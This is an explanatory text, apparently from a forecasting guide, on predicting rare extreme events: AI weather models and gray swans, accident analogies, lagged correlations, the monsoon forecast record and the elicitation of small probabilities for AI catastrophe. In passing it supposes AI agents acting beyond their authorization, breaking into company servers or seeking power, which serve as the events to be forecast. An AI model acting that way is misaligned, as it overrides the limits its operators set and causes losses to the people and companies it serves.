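An AI weather model, which is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, also depends on past cases, though it does not look up individual analogs. Researchers can retrain it with some of those cases removed to test what happens when a coming event is more extreme than anything in the record. Meteorologists call such events gray swans if they are physically possible.

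Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 copies of the weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets. They tested the copies on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, the strongest level. In their data, a Category 5 storm has a central pressure below 970 hectopascals, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

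| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Cyclones of Category 3 to 5 removed worldwide | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hectopascals |
| Cyclones of Category 3 to 5 removed from one ocean basin | Storms strengthened there, but less accurately than with all the data |

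The model had no strong cyclones in its training data, and its forecasts stayed close to the strongest tropical storms in that data. When a forecast started from a stronger storm, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Its accuracy on ordinary weather was as good as before, so nobody could have discovered the problem from its average score.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help because they work the same way. A forecaster choosing analogies should therefore give more weight to a shared cause than to equal size.

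FourCastNet is an older model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it took little compute to train. They expected newer models to have the same weakness but could not test this directly. A storm in Dubai in April 2024 gave them a chance to examine two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS. According to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Dubai's airport received 144 mm of rain, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues averaged the rain over a wider area and found a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest figure for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Both models nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

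GraphCast may have relied on similar storms rather than extrapolated, since such storms had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To find out whether its forecast depended on them, the researchers trained the model further on altered data in which no such storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

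The experiment is good evidence that the model applies what it learns about storms in one place to storms in another. It is weaker evidence that the original forecast needed those storms, because the altered data hid them and also falsely implied that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm. Training a new model without the storms would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

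A model can underpredict an extreme event even when its training data includes a similar one. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to smoothing, the tendency of neural networks to blur small, intense features.

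*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast and two other AI models with a leading physics-based model on a much larger set of events, about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. The AI models were mostly better on ordinary days, but the physics-based model was better on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. One heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points, so the records came from far fewer independent events, but the results for 2018 were similar.

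Physics-based models can forecast record-breaking events better than methods that rely on past cases, because their equations still hold in conditions that nobody has observed. Forecasters of AI accidents have no such equations. The closest substitute is probably a fault tree built from data on component failures.

An unprecedented event can also have ordinary parts that are easier to predict. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 cyclones from 2025. It found that FGN, a newer AI model, predicted the positions of about 90% of them better than a leading physics-based system did, though FGN still tended to underestimate their strongest winds. A cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. Similarly, a forecaster might use data on ordinary software updates to estimate how quickly a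 faulty agent would spread, while remaining very unsure how much damage it would do.

Better data may correct some of these errors. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that Google trained partly on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model predicted path, strength and size at least a day further ahead, on average, than leading operational models. But its training data included strong cyclones, so this result does not show that it could predict a storm stronger than any in that data.

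Forecasters can also create the cases that are missing. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would send the storm into the US East Coast. The simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but had a much lower central pressure. Simulated storms like this are useful for planning an evacuation or testing a building design, but they do not show how often such a storm would occur, so they cannot supply the probability in a forecast.

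### Do serious accidents halt a technology?

Analogies are often the only evidence about how people will respond to a kind of accident that has not happened yet. For example, if an AI agent acting outside its authorization causes $100 million of damage, will the country where it happens stop using agents of that kind for at least three months, starting within a year?

The table lists seven well-known accidents. The similarity ratings are illustrative, and are higher if the failure was in software and if many companies depended on the technology, because both seem likely to affect whether a country could stop using it. The last column shows the estimate without that row's case.

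| Accident | What followed | National halt? | Similarity (0–10) | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg airship fire, 1937 | Germany ended passenger airship flights | Yes | 2 | 20% |
| Comet airliner crashes, 1954 | Britain had no passenger jets in service until 1958 | Yes | 4 | 14% |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Most US reactors kept running | No | 3 | 28% |
| Challenger, 1986 | US crewed spaceflight stopped for 32 months | Yes | 2 | 20% |
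| Knight Capital's trading loss, 2012 | Automated trading continued | No | 8 | 33% |
| Death caused by an Uber self-driving car, 2018 | Uber paused its tests, but other companies continued | No | 7 | 32% |
| CrowdStrike's faulty software update, 2024 | Companies kept using such software | No | 6 | 31% |

Three of the seven accidents (43%) led to a halt. But these three account for only 8 of the total similarity score of 32, so the weighted estimate is 25%. A forecaster using Green and Armstrong's rule would take the outcome of the closest case, Knight Capital, and forecast no halt. In their experiment, that rule was right 46% of the time, while four ways of combining all the analogies were right only 39% to 40% of the time. But the rule gives only a single outcome, so anyone who needs a probability has to combine the cases.

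Leaving out one case moves the estimate to between 14% and 33%. The Comet has the largest effect because it supplies half of the weight in favour of a halt. Rating it 8 instead of 4 would raise the estimate to 33%. The definition of a halt matters more than the ratings. If a pause by one company counted as a halt, the Uber case would change to a yes and the estimate would rise to 47%.

Unequal weights also reduce the amount of evidence. The effective number of cases is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 32²/182, or about 5.6, slightly fewer than the seven cases in the table.

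A bigger problem is that a list made from memory probably contains too many accidents that led to halts, because people remember accidents partly for the dramatic events that followed. Adding three forgotten accidents that led to no halt, each with a similarity of 5, would lower the estimate to 17%. A better method would take every accident above a certain size from insurers' or regulators' records and have people who do not know what happened next rate the similarity, although few such people exist for accidents this famous.

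The three halts all involved a technology with few operators, and travellers could take a ship or a propeller plane instead of an airship or a jet. Thousands of companies use AI agents, so a government would find it harder to stop them all. This is a plausible reason to go below 25%, but it is easy to find something that three cases share. A forecaster might reasonably settle on 20%, with a plausible range of 10% to 35%. Some people think AI is too different from any earlier technology for such comparisons to be worth much.

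The answer has little effect on the worked question. If a smaller accident caused a halt early in 2027, agents would have less opportunity to do damage for the rest of the year. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an accident and a 25% chance that it leads to a halt, and that a halt would cut the year's use of agents from two units to one. The chance of a $100 million loss would then fall from 8.4% to 8.2%. Even if the accident were certain to lead to a halt, the estimate would fall only to 7.6%. This calculation leaves out an effect that would raise the estimate, since a serious accident early in the year would also suggest that agents are more dangerous than the forecaster had assumed.

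## Forecasting from earlier signals with lagged correlations

A serious accident early in the year could change the estimate for the worked question, but other signals might change it before any accident happens. A lagged correlation measures how closely one series follows another after a fixed delay. Forecasters of the Indian monsoon have used such correlations for more than a century and have repeatedly found signals that worked on past data and then failed.

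### From a correlation to a forecast

In this invented record, a health officer measures monthly rain and counts the mosquitoes in each trap.

| Month | Rain (mm) | Mosquitoes per trap |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | – |
| February | 60 | 12 |
| March | 40 | 31 |
| April | 80 | 22 |
| May | 50 | 38 |
| June | 30 | 27 |
| July | 70 | 15 |

The correlation at a lag of k months is

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ)²],

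where xₜ is the rain in month t, yₜ₊ₖ is the number of mosquitoes k months later, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the values used. The result is always between −1 and +1. Rain and mosquitoes in the same month have a correlation of −0.54, which might suggest that rain gets rid of mosquitoes. At a lag of one month the correlation is 0.99, because mosquitoes breed in the pools that rain leaves behind.

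To forecast, the officer chooses the predictor and the lag, fits a straight line to the pairs, and puts in the predictor's latest value. Here the line is roughly 3 + 0.45 × last month's rain, so July's 70 mm gives a forecast of about 35 mosquitoes per trap in August. The officer can't forecast further ahead than the lag without also forecasting the rain.

Correlations are rarely this strong. Using a predictor with a correlation of r, instead of always forecasting the average, multiplies the typical error by √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the error by 56%, but 0.5 cuts it by only 13%.

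### Removing the trend

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the usual test, the odds against such a result arising by chance were many millions to one, but Yule considered it "simply a fluke" that would disappear in a much longer record.

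The usual test assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, but both series fell steadily for decades. Yule illustrated the problem with two long waves that have no correlation over a full cycle. Over a short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1. Shifting one series by a few years makes little difference, so two series that rise steadily will correlate at almost any lag.

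A series can also wander without having a trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long. Their test should have found a false relationship 5% of the time, but it found one about three quarters of the time. With five unrelated predictors instead of one, it found one 96% of the time.

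The simplest remedy is to correlate the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. In the same simulations, this reduced the rate of false relationships to 8% with one predictor and 6% with five. Granger and Newbold also cite a study of British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962, in which two predictors explained 99% of the variation in levels but none of the variation in changes.

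Using year-to-year changes instead of levels can also hide a real relationship. If a cause works slowly over many years, those changes may be mostly noise. Granger and Newbold therefore suggest modeling the levels and the changes separately and interpreting the two models together. A forecaster who finds a relationship only in the levels should be very suspicious of it.

### Counting the independent values

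Even without a trend, a high value is often followed by another high value. The correlation between a series and itself one step earlier is called its autocorrelation. When both series have strong autocorrelation, each new pair of values adds little information. Bretherton (1999), in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*, gives a formula for the effective sample size,

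n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂),

where n is the number of pairs and r₁ and r₂ are the autocorrelations of the two series. With 15 yearly values and autocorrelations of 0.8, this gives 15 × 0.36/1.64, or about 3. With 15 independent pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.51 to pass the usual 5% test. With three, it has to exceed 0.997.

In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where any correlation had to be due to chance. With the uncorrected test, about 35% of the regions were significantly correlated. A more elaborate correction of their own reduced this to 2.6%.

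The correction works best in long records, where forecasters need it least. The formula relies on autocorrelation fading well before the record ends, and Bretherton warns that the estimate can be very uncertain otherwise. Estimates from short records also tend to understate autocorrelation. In the example above, a forecaster who estimated an autocorrelation of 0.6 instead of the true 0.8 would count seven independent values instead of three.

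### Counting the predictors tried

A forecaster who tests 40 predictors at three lags each makes 120 comparisons. At the 5% level, about six will pass by luck even if none of the predictors is useful. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8%.

One simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 independent values, a correlation then has to exceed about 0.8 instead of 0.51. This will reject many real but moderate signals, so it is better to start with a few predictors that have a plausible mechanism. The count has to include every predictor that the forecaster or their colleagues tried and dropped, though people seldom write these down.

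Combining many predictors in one equation causes a similar problem. If someone fits 16 useless predictors to 30 independent years of data, the equation will on average appear to explain 55% of the variation (16/29).

### The Indian monsoon

Most of India's rain falls between June and September, so farmers and the government want to know in spring how much to expect. According to Down To Earth's *Weathering the drought*, the first official forecast came in 1886. Henry Blanford, the first head of the India Meteorological Department, based his method on snow in the Himalayas. Gilbert Walker, a mathematician who later ran the department, added many measurements of temperature and pressure from around the world. He also found the Southern Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure between the Pacific and the Indian Ocean that forecasters still use. Walker knew that such a wide search could turn up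 correlations by chance, and in 1914 he published a test that allowed for the number of predictors tried.

In 1988 the department began using an equation with 16 predictors. The table gives some of its results and those of later models. Rainfall counts as normal if it is within 10% of the long-term average.

| Year | Forecast (% of average) | Observed (% of average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 102 | 101 |
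| 1990 | 101 | 106 |
| 1991 | 94 | 91 |
| 2002 | Normal | 81 |
| 2004 | No deficit | 87 |
| 2015 | Deficit | 86 |

The first three rows come from India Environment Portal's *Clearing the clouds*, which also reports that the model predicted the very heavy rains of 1988. According to Lok Sabha's *Prediction of Monsoons* (2002), a minister told India's parliament in December 2002 that the model had correctly predicted normal rainfall for 14 years until that summer.

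That record is much less impressive than it sounds. Frontline's *Flaws in a forecast model* points out that rainfall is normal in about 70% of years. Every monsoon from 1989 to 2001 was normal, so someone who forecast "normal" every year without looking at any data would have been right all 13 times. The model also forecast an exact amount each year, with an error margin of 4 percentage points. Frontline counted nine years since 1988, about 70% of the total, when rainfall fell outside that margin. Even if the department had meant the margin to cover only two years in three, rainfall should have fallen outside it about half as often.

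In 2002, rainfall was 19% below normal for the season and 49% below normal for July. The model did not predict the deficit. According to Press Information Bureau's *A multi-pronged approach* (2002), neither did any other method based on past correlations, nor the leading global climate models. The model's failure therefore does not prove that a physics-based model would have done better than one based on correlations.

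The department dropped the 16-predictor equation and introduced three new models, according to Down To Earth's *IMD overhauls monsoon forecast system*. In 2004 its models failed to predict another deficit. Gadgil, Rajeevan and Nanjundiah (2005), in *Monsoon prediction*, examined the department's forecasts back to 1932 and found no improvement in skill over seven decades, despite repeated changes to the models. Down To Earth's *Perfect model?* describes a rival model whose developer promoted it because it could "hindcast" the 2002 drought. A successful hindcast is weak evidence, since anyone who already knows about a drought can adjust a model until it predicts it.

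*Performance of the operational and experimental long-range forecasts* (Pai, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports that the department did better in 2015, when it forecast a deficient monsoon for the first time and was right. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often brings drought to India, was already under way. But the department's first forecast that spring had predicted too much rain. An equally strong El Niño in 1997 was followed by normal rainfall, so even a signal with a known mechanism can fail in a particular year.

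### Lagged signals that kept some skill

Forecasts of El Niño itself have been more successful. The ocean changes slowly, so the temperature of the Pacific in late summer, including the warm water below the surface, predicts its winter temperature well. Forecasts that span the northern spring are much less accurate, because small disturbances can then grow quickly in either direction.

El Niño also helps predict Atlantic hurricanes, since it strengthens the winds that tear developing storms apart. Forecasts issued in August, shortly before the peak of the season, are usually better than those issued in April. Philip Klotzbach and William Gray of Colorado State University also published numerical forecasts in December. They stopped in 2011 because 20 years of December forecasts had shown no skill, even though their method had performed well on the past data they used to develop it.

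In both cases, the useful signals have a known physical mechanism and a lead time of months rather than a year. Forecasters have also issued enough predictions to learn which signals work. A signal of AI accidents would need a similar record before it deserved much trust.

### Signals before yes-or-no events

An ordinary correlation is of little use when the outcome is so rare that nearly every value is zero. The forecaster can instead compare how often a signal came before the event with how often it was present overall.

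Engineers failed to make this comparison the night before Challenger's last flight. They knew cold might damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but they looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals. Those flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so there seemed to be no pattern. The official accident report added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If seven of the 24 flights had suffered damage at random, the chance that all four cold ones were among them would have been about 0.3%.

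For a rarer event, suppose a forecaster has 100 months of data with three accidents, and a signal that was present in 40 of those months. The signal was present before all three accidents. The chance of this happening by luck is 0.4³, or about 6%. If the forecaster checks 20 independent, equally common signals, the chance that at least one of them precedes all three accidents by luck is 73%. With 20 signals, it would take seven accidents, all preceded by the same signal, to bring the chance of such a coincidence below 5%.

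If there are good reasons to trust the signal, Bayes' rule turns it into a forecast:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of accidents preceded by it / share of quiet months with it).

Before considering the signal, the odds of an accident in a given month are 3 to 97. The signal preceded all three accidents, but Laplace's rule gives a more cautious estimate of 80% for how often it precedes one. It was also present in 37 of the 97 quiet months, or 38%. Dividing 80% by 38% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so the signal's presence raises the chance of an accident from 3% to only 6%, and about 94% of its appearances would be false alarms. When the signal is absent, the chance of an accident falls to 1%.

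### What signals exist for AI?

Researchers have proposed many signals of danger from AI, but hardly any have a long record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that no real-time indicators exist that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability. It suggests that AI companies track the number and length of experiments that agents run, the share of code written by AI, and agents' error rates. It also recommends public dashboards that combine test results with measures of how widely people use autonomous agents in critical work. The measure of use is probably the most relevant to the worked question, because it would also give the forecaster the exposure.

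Some companies already use test results as signals. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes "early warning evaluations", which raise an alert when a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework's risk monitoring system half marks and recommended tracking risk indicators other than capabilities. A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a company's servers, but not whether it will try or how much the company would lose.

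Near misses are another obvious candidate, but the published counts are difficult to use because they mix different kinds of events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes its index of AI incidents as very noisy because it combines harms, attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and lawsuits. If a company gets better at catching misuse, thwarted attempts may rise while harms fall. The paper's measure of use also comes mostly from consumer products, although the paper is mainly about agents and business use.

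Data on reporting rates is also missing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the relevant systems and what share of incidents is reported.

### Incident counts against a capability index

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether increases in AI capability lead to more incidents a year later. The forecaster has a capability index that rises ten points a year from 2023 to 2026, and incident counts of 100, 150, 225 and 338. These counts grow by 50% a year, as reported incidents did from 2022 to 2024.

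The correlation between the two series is 0.98, or 0.99 at a lag of one year. Both figures are nearly worthless as evidence because almost anything that rose steadily over those years, such as the world's population, would give a correlation about as high. Using yearly changes instead of levels, with a lag of one year, leaves only two pairs. Any two points lie on a straight line, so their correlation can only be +1 or −1, unless one of the series changed by the same amount in both pairs.

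Quarterly data would help a little. Four years contain 16 quarters, which leaves 14 pairs of changes at a lag of one quarter. If the true correlation between the changes were 0.3, and the pairs were independent, the usual test would detect it only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 85 quarters, or 21 years. The quarterly counts also depend partly on when the editors of incident databases searched for old cases.

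Capability might still be a major cause of incidents, but four years of totals can't show whether the relationship is strong or weak. Another problem is that developers react to warnings. If a model does badly on a safety test and its developer responds by restricting its internet access, fewer incidents than usual may follow. The test would then look useless as a signal because the developer had acted on its result.

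Comparing many models or companies over the same period is more promising than comparing a few years. A forecaster with test results for 50 models could check whether those that broke rules more often in testing also did so more often in use. Companies would still have to publish both rates and the number of runs. The comparison would provide little direct evidence about $100 million losses, but it could help forecasters decide which tests to follow.

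No signal so far, including the eight break-ins of 2026, has a record that would justify changing the 8% estimate for the worked question. There are no comparable earlier years that would show how often such break-ins occur without a large loss following.

### Choosing signals by judgment

A forecaster can still decide in advance which events would change the estimate. Suppose no $100 million loss has occurred by the end of June 2027. If the year's two units of use are spread evenly, the model behind the 8% gives a 4.4% chance of one in the second half. The forecaster's chosen signal is any loss of at least $10 million caused by an unauthorised agent in the first half. The forecaster guesses that such a loss would occur in 60% of the cases where a $100 million loss follows, and in 15% of the others.

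The signal would then raise the estimate for the second half from 4.4% to 15%, and its absence would lower it to 2.1%. The chance of seeing the signal is about 17%. The 60% and 15% inputs are guesses, but people can argue about them before the event and check later whether the forecaster updated as promised.

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a procedure for finding such signals. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would greatly change that probability. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given an earlier event in the same tree. The researchers turned the answers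 into 75 precisely worded questions.

They scored the questions by "value of information", which measures how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate. A signal scores poorly if it would hardly change the estimate or almost never occurs. They express the score as the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The $10 million signal would remove about 12% of the uncertainty, measured as entropy.

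Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions quickly and then a smaller set more carefully. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

| Question | Deadline | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause many deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 2050 | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | 2030 | 3.6% |
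| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years? | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Highest-scoring popular question | 2030 | 0.3% |

Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the platforms were not trying to find informative signals.

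The comparison also favoured the new questions because the superforecasters' quick ratings had helped determine which interview questions reached the final survey, while the platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity. With so few raters, one person could have a large effect on a question's score. The second question's score in the table comes largely from one strongly positive opinion, and every question had at least one rater who found it nearly useless.

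Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. On average, they found questions with answers by 2030 much less informative than questions with answers between 2050 and 2070 (0.6% against 5.9%). This makes early warning difficult, because the signals that would change these experts' minds most are decades away.

Another limitation is that a high score only shows that people expect to change their minds in response to a signal. They may be wrong to do so, because the signal may not predict anything. The institute encountered a related problem in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that the two groups agreed on many short-term questions but disagreed strongly about the long-term risks. If both groups expect the same result in 2030,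 observing it can't show which group is right about 2100.

The procedure also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 questions to write, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions. The public can now forecast four of their most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), and estimate the risk of extinction depending on how each turns out.

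The method is probably more useful for the worked question than for forecasting extinction. A forecaster who chooses a $10 million loss as a signal will know within months whether it occurred, and can repeat the exercise every year with other signals and smaller losses.

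## Getting small probabilities from people and AI models, and combining estimates

The 60% and 15% behind the $10 million signal were a forecaster's guesses, as was the prior behind the 8% estimate. With so few cases, forecasters can hardly avoid asking people or AI models for numbers. The answers are much less reliable when the probabilities are small, partly because the same person may give very different numbers depending on how the question is asked.

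### Why small probabilities are hard to state

People learn little from experience about very small probabilities. A forecaster who assigns 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. At 0.01%, it would take 10,000 events to expect one. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a whole career without finding out.

Percentages also make very low probabilities hard to express. Many people answer in whole numbers, so their smallest answer above zero is 1%, whether they mean one in 100 or one in a million. Mistakes also tend to raise the average, because answers can't go below 0%. If 95 out of 100 people answer 0% and the other five misread the question and answer 50%, the average is 2.5%. Taking the median fixes this problem but doesn't correct for people rounding up to 1%.

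A single figure can also hide how much people's answers varied. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, has run some of the largest surveys of this kind. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that his institute's estimates could be too high or too low.

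### The same question in percentages and in odds

The best evidence of the problem comes from the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Alongside it, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for probabilities in percent. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table gives the median answers.

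| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public, in percent | Public, as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second format lowered the public's estimate by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. People could not plausibly have changed their minds that much between the two surveys.

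The odds of one in 15 million look far too low, which is a reason to doubt that the percentages were inflated and that the odds are closer to what people believe. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 13,000 over the same period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is probably lower, but nuclear weapons add to their total risk.

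The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the odds format, because the examples changed at the same time. They included a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People may have picked a number near the smallest of these probabilities. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested better tests, such as writing the same examples as percentages, or using odds with everyday examples like rolling a five.

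Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself in that discussion, argued that most of the experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect on experts even a thousandth as large would still change their answers by a factor of several hundred. He also said that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". No format seems to have a good enough track record to be relied on alone.

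A forecaster can at least ask in both formats and show people any conflict between their answers. Someone who answers both "2%" and "1 in 30 million" has to choose one or admit to having no definite belief. It may also help to ask whether the event is more or less likely than a house fire on a given street this year. The forecaster can also test each format on rare events with known frequencies to see which brings people closer to the truth. The choice of format matters less for the worked question, because people regularly deal with probabilities around 8%. It would matter a great deal if the threshold were $10 billion.

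### Current estimates of an AI catastrophe

Several groups have published estimates that seem to contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and collects forecasts from AI models for its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives results from both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Hadshar summarises what superforecasters said about AI in the 2022 tournament.

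| Panel and date | What counts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | – | 2.1% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, four AI models, 10 September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
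| MIT Delphi study, 272 experts, September–November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks, highest 21.5% | – | – |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | – |

The Delphi study's highest figure for 2030, 21.5%, is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3%. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the events were defined. In the same survey and the same weeks, LEAP experts gave one event a 2% chance of happening by 2050 and a smaller event a 62% chance, a factor of 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports that, if the smaller event happens by 2050, these experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly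 16% by 2031, much closer to the Delphi study's 21.5% than to 0.3%.

The comparison is rough because the smaller LEAP event and the Delphi study's catastrophe share only the $100 billion threshold. LEAP required 50 deaths instead of a million, which should make its event more likely, but the Delphi study also counted intangible harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, which should raise the probability of its catastrophe.

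News coverage can omit details of how a study defines an outcome. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. But the study would also count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

Other features of the Delphi study may have raised its figures. Saeri and colleagues report averages, while LEAP and AIRO use medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 5.9%. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that their panel consists of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts.

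The answer format may also have raised the experts' estimates of catastrophe. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among categories tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20 points each. That tendency would help explain why the average chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks, even when experts imagined practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

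Readers also cannot simply combine the estimates for the 24 risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. One AI-assisted attack could also count toward several of the 24 risks.

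Estimates can differ even when the definitions are similar. AIRO's 6% by 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2%, although the two questions are nearly the same. Estimates also depend on beliefs about AI progress. The median LEAP expert gave a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow. The figures rise to 1% and 5% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

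Some people also seem to give higher estimates than others across different risks. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about such risks is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But superforecasters do not always give lower estimates than experts. In the 2026 survey, they gave the smaller AI-driven event a 70% chance by 2050, while the experts gave it 62%.

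### Asking AI models

AI models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, so the Forecasting Research Institute can ask them about many dates and sizes of harm every week for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, with only one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The institute then takes the median, giving each model the same weight.

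For 2050, the four forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast is therefore well below the other three, which the median alone doesn't show.

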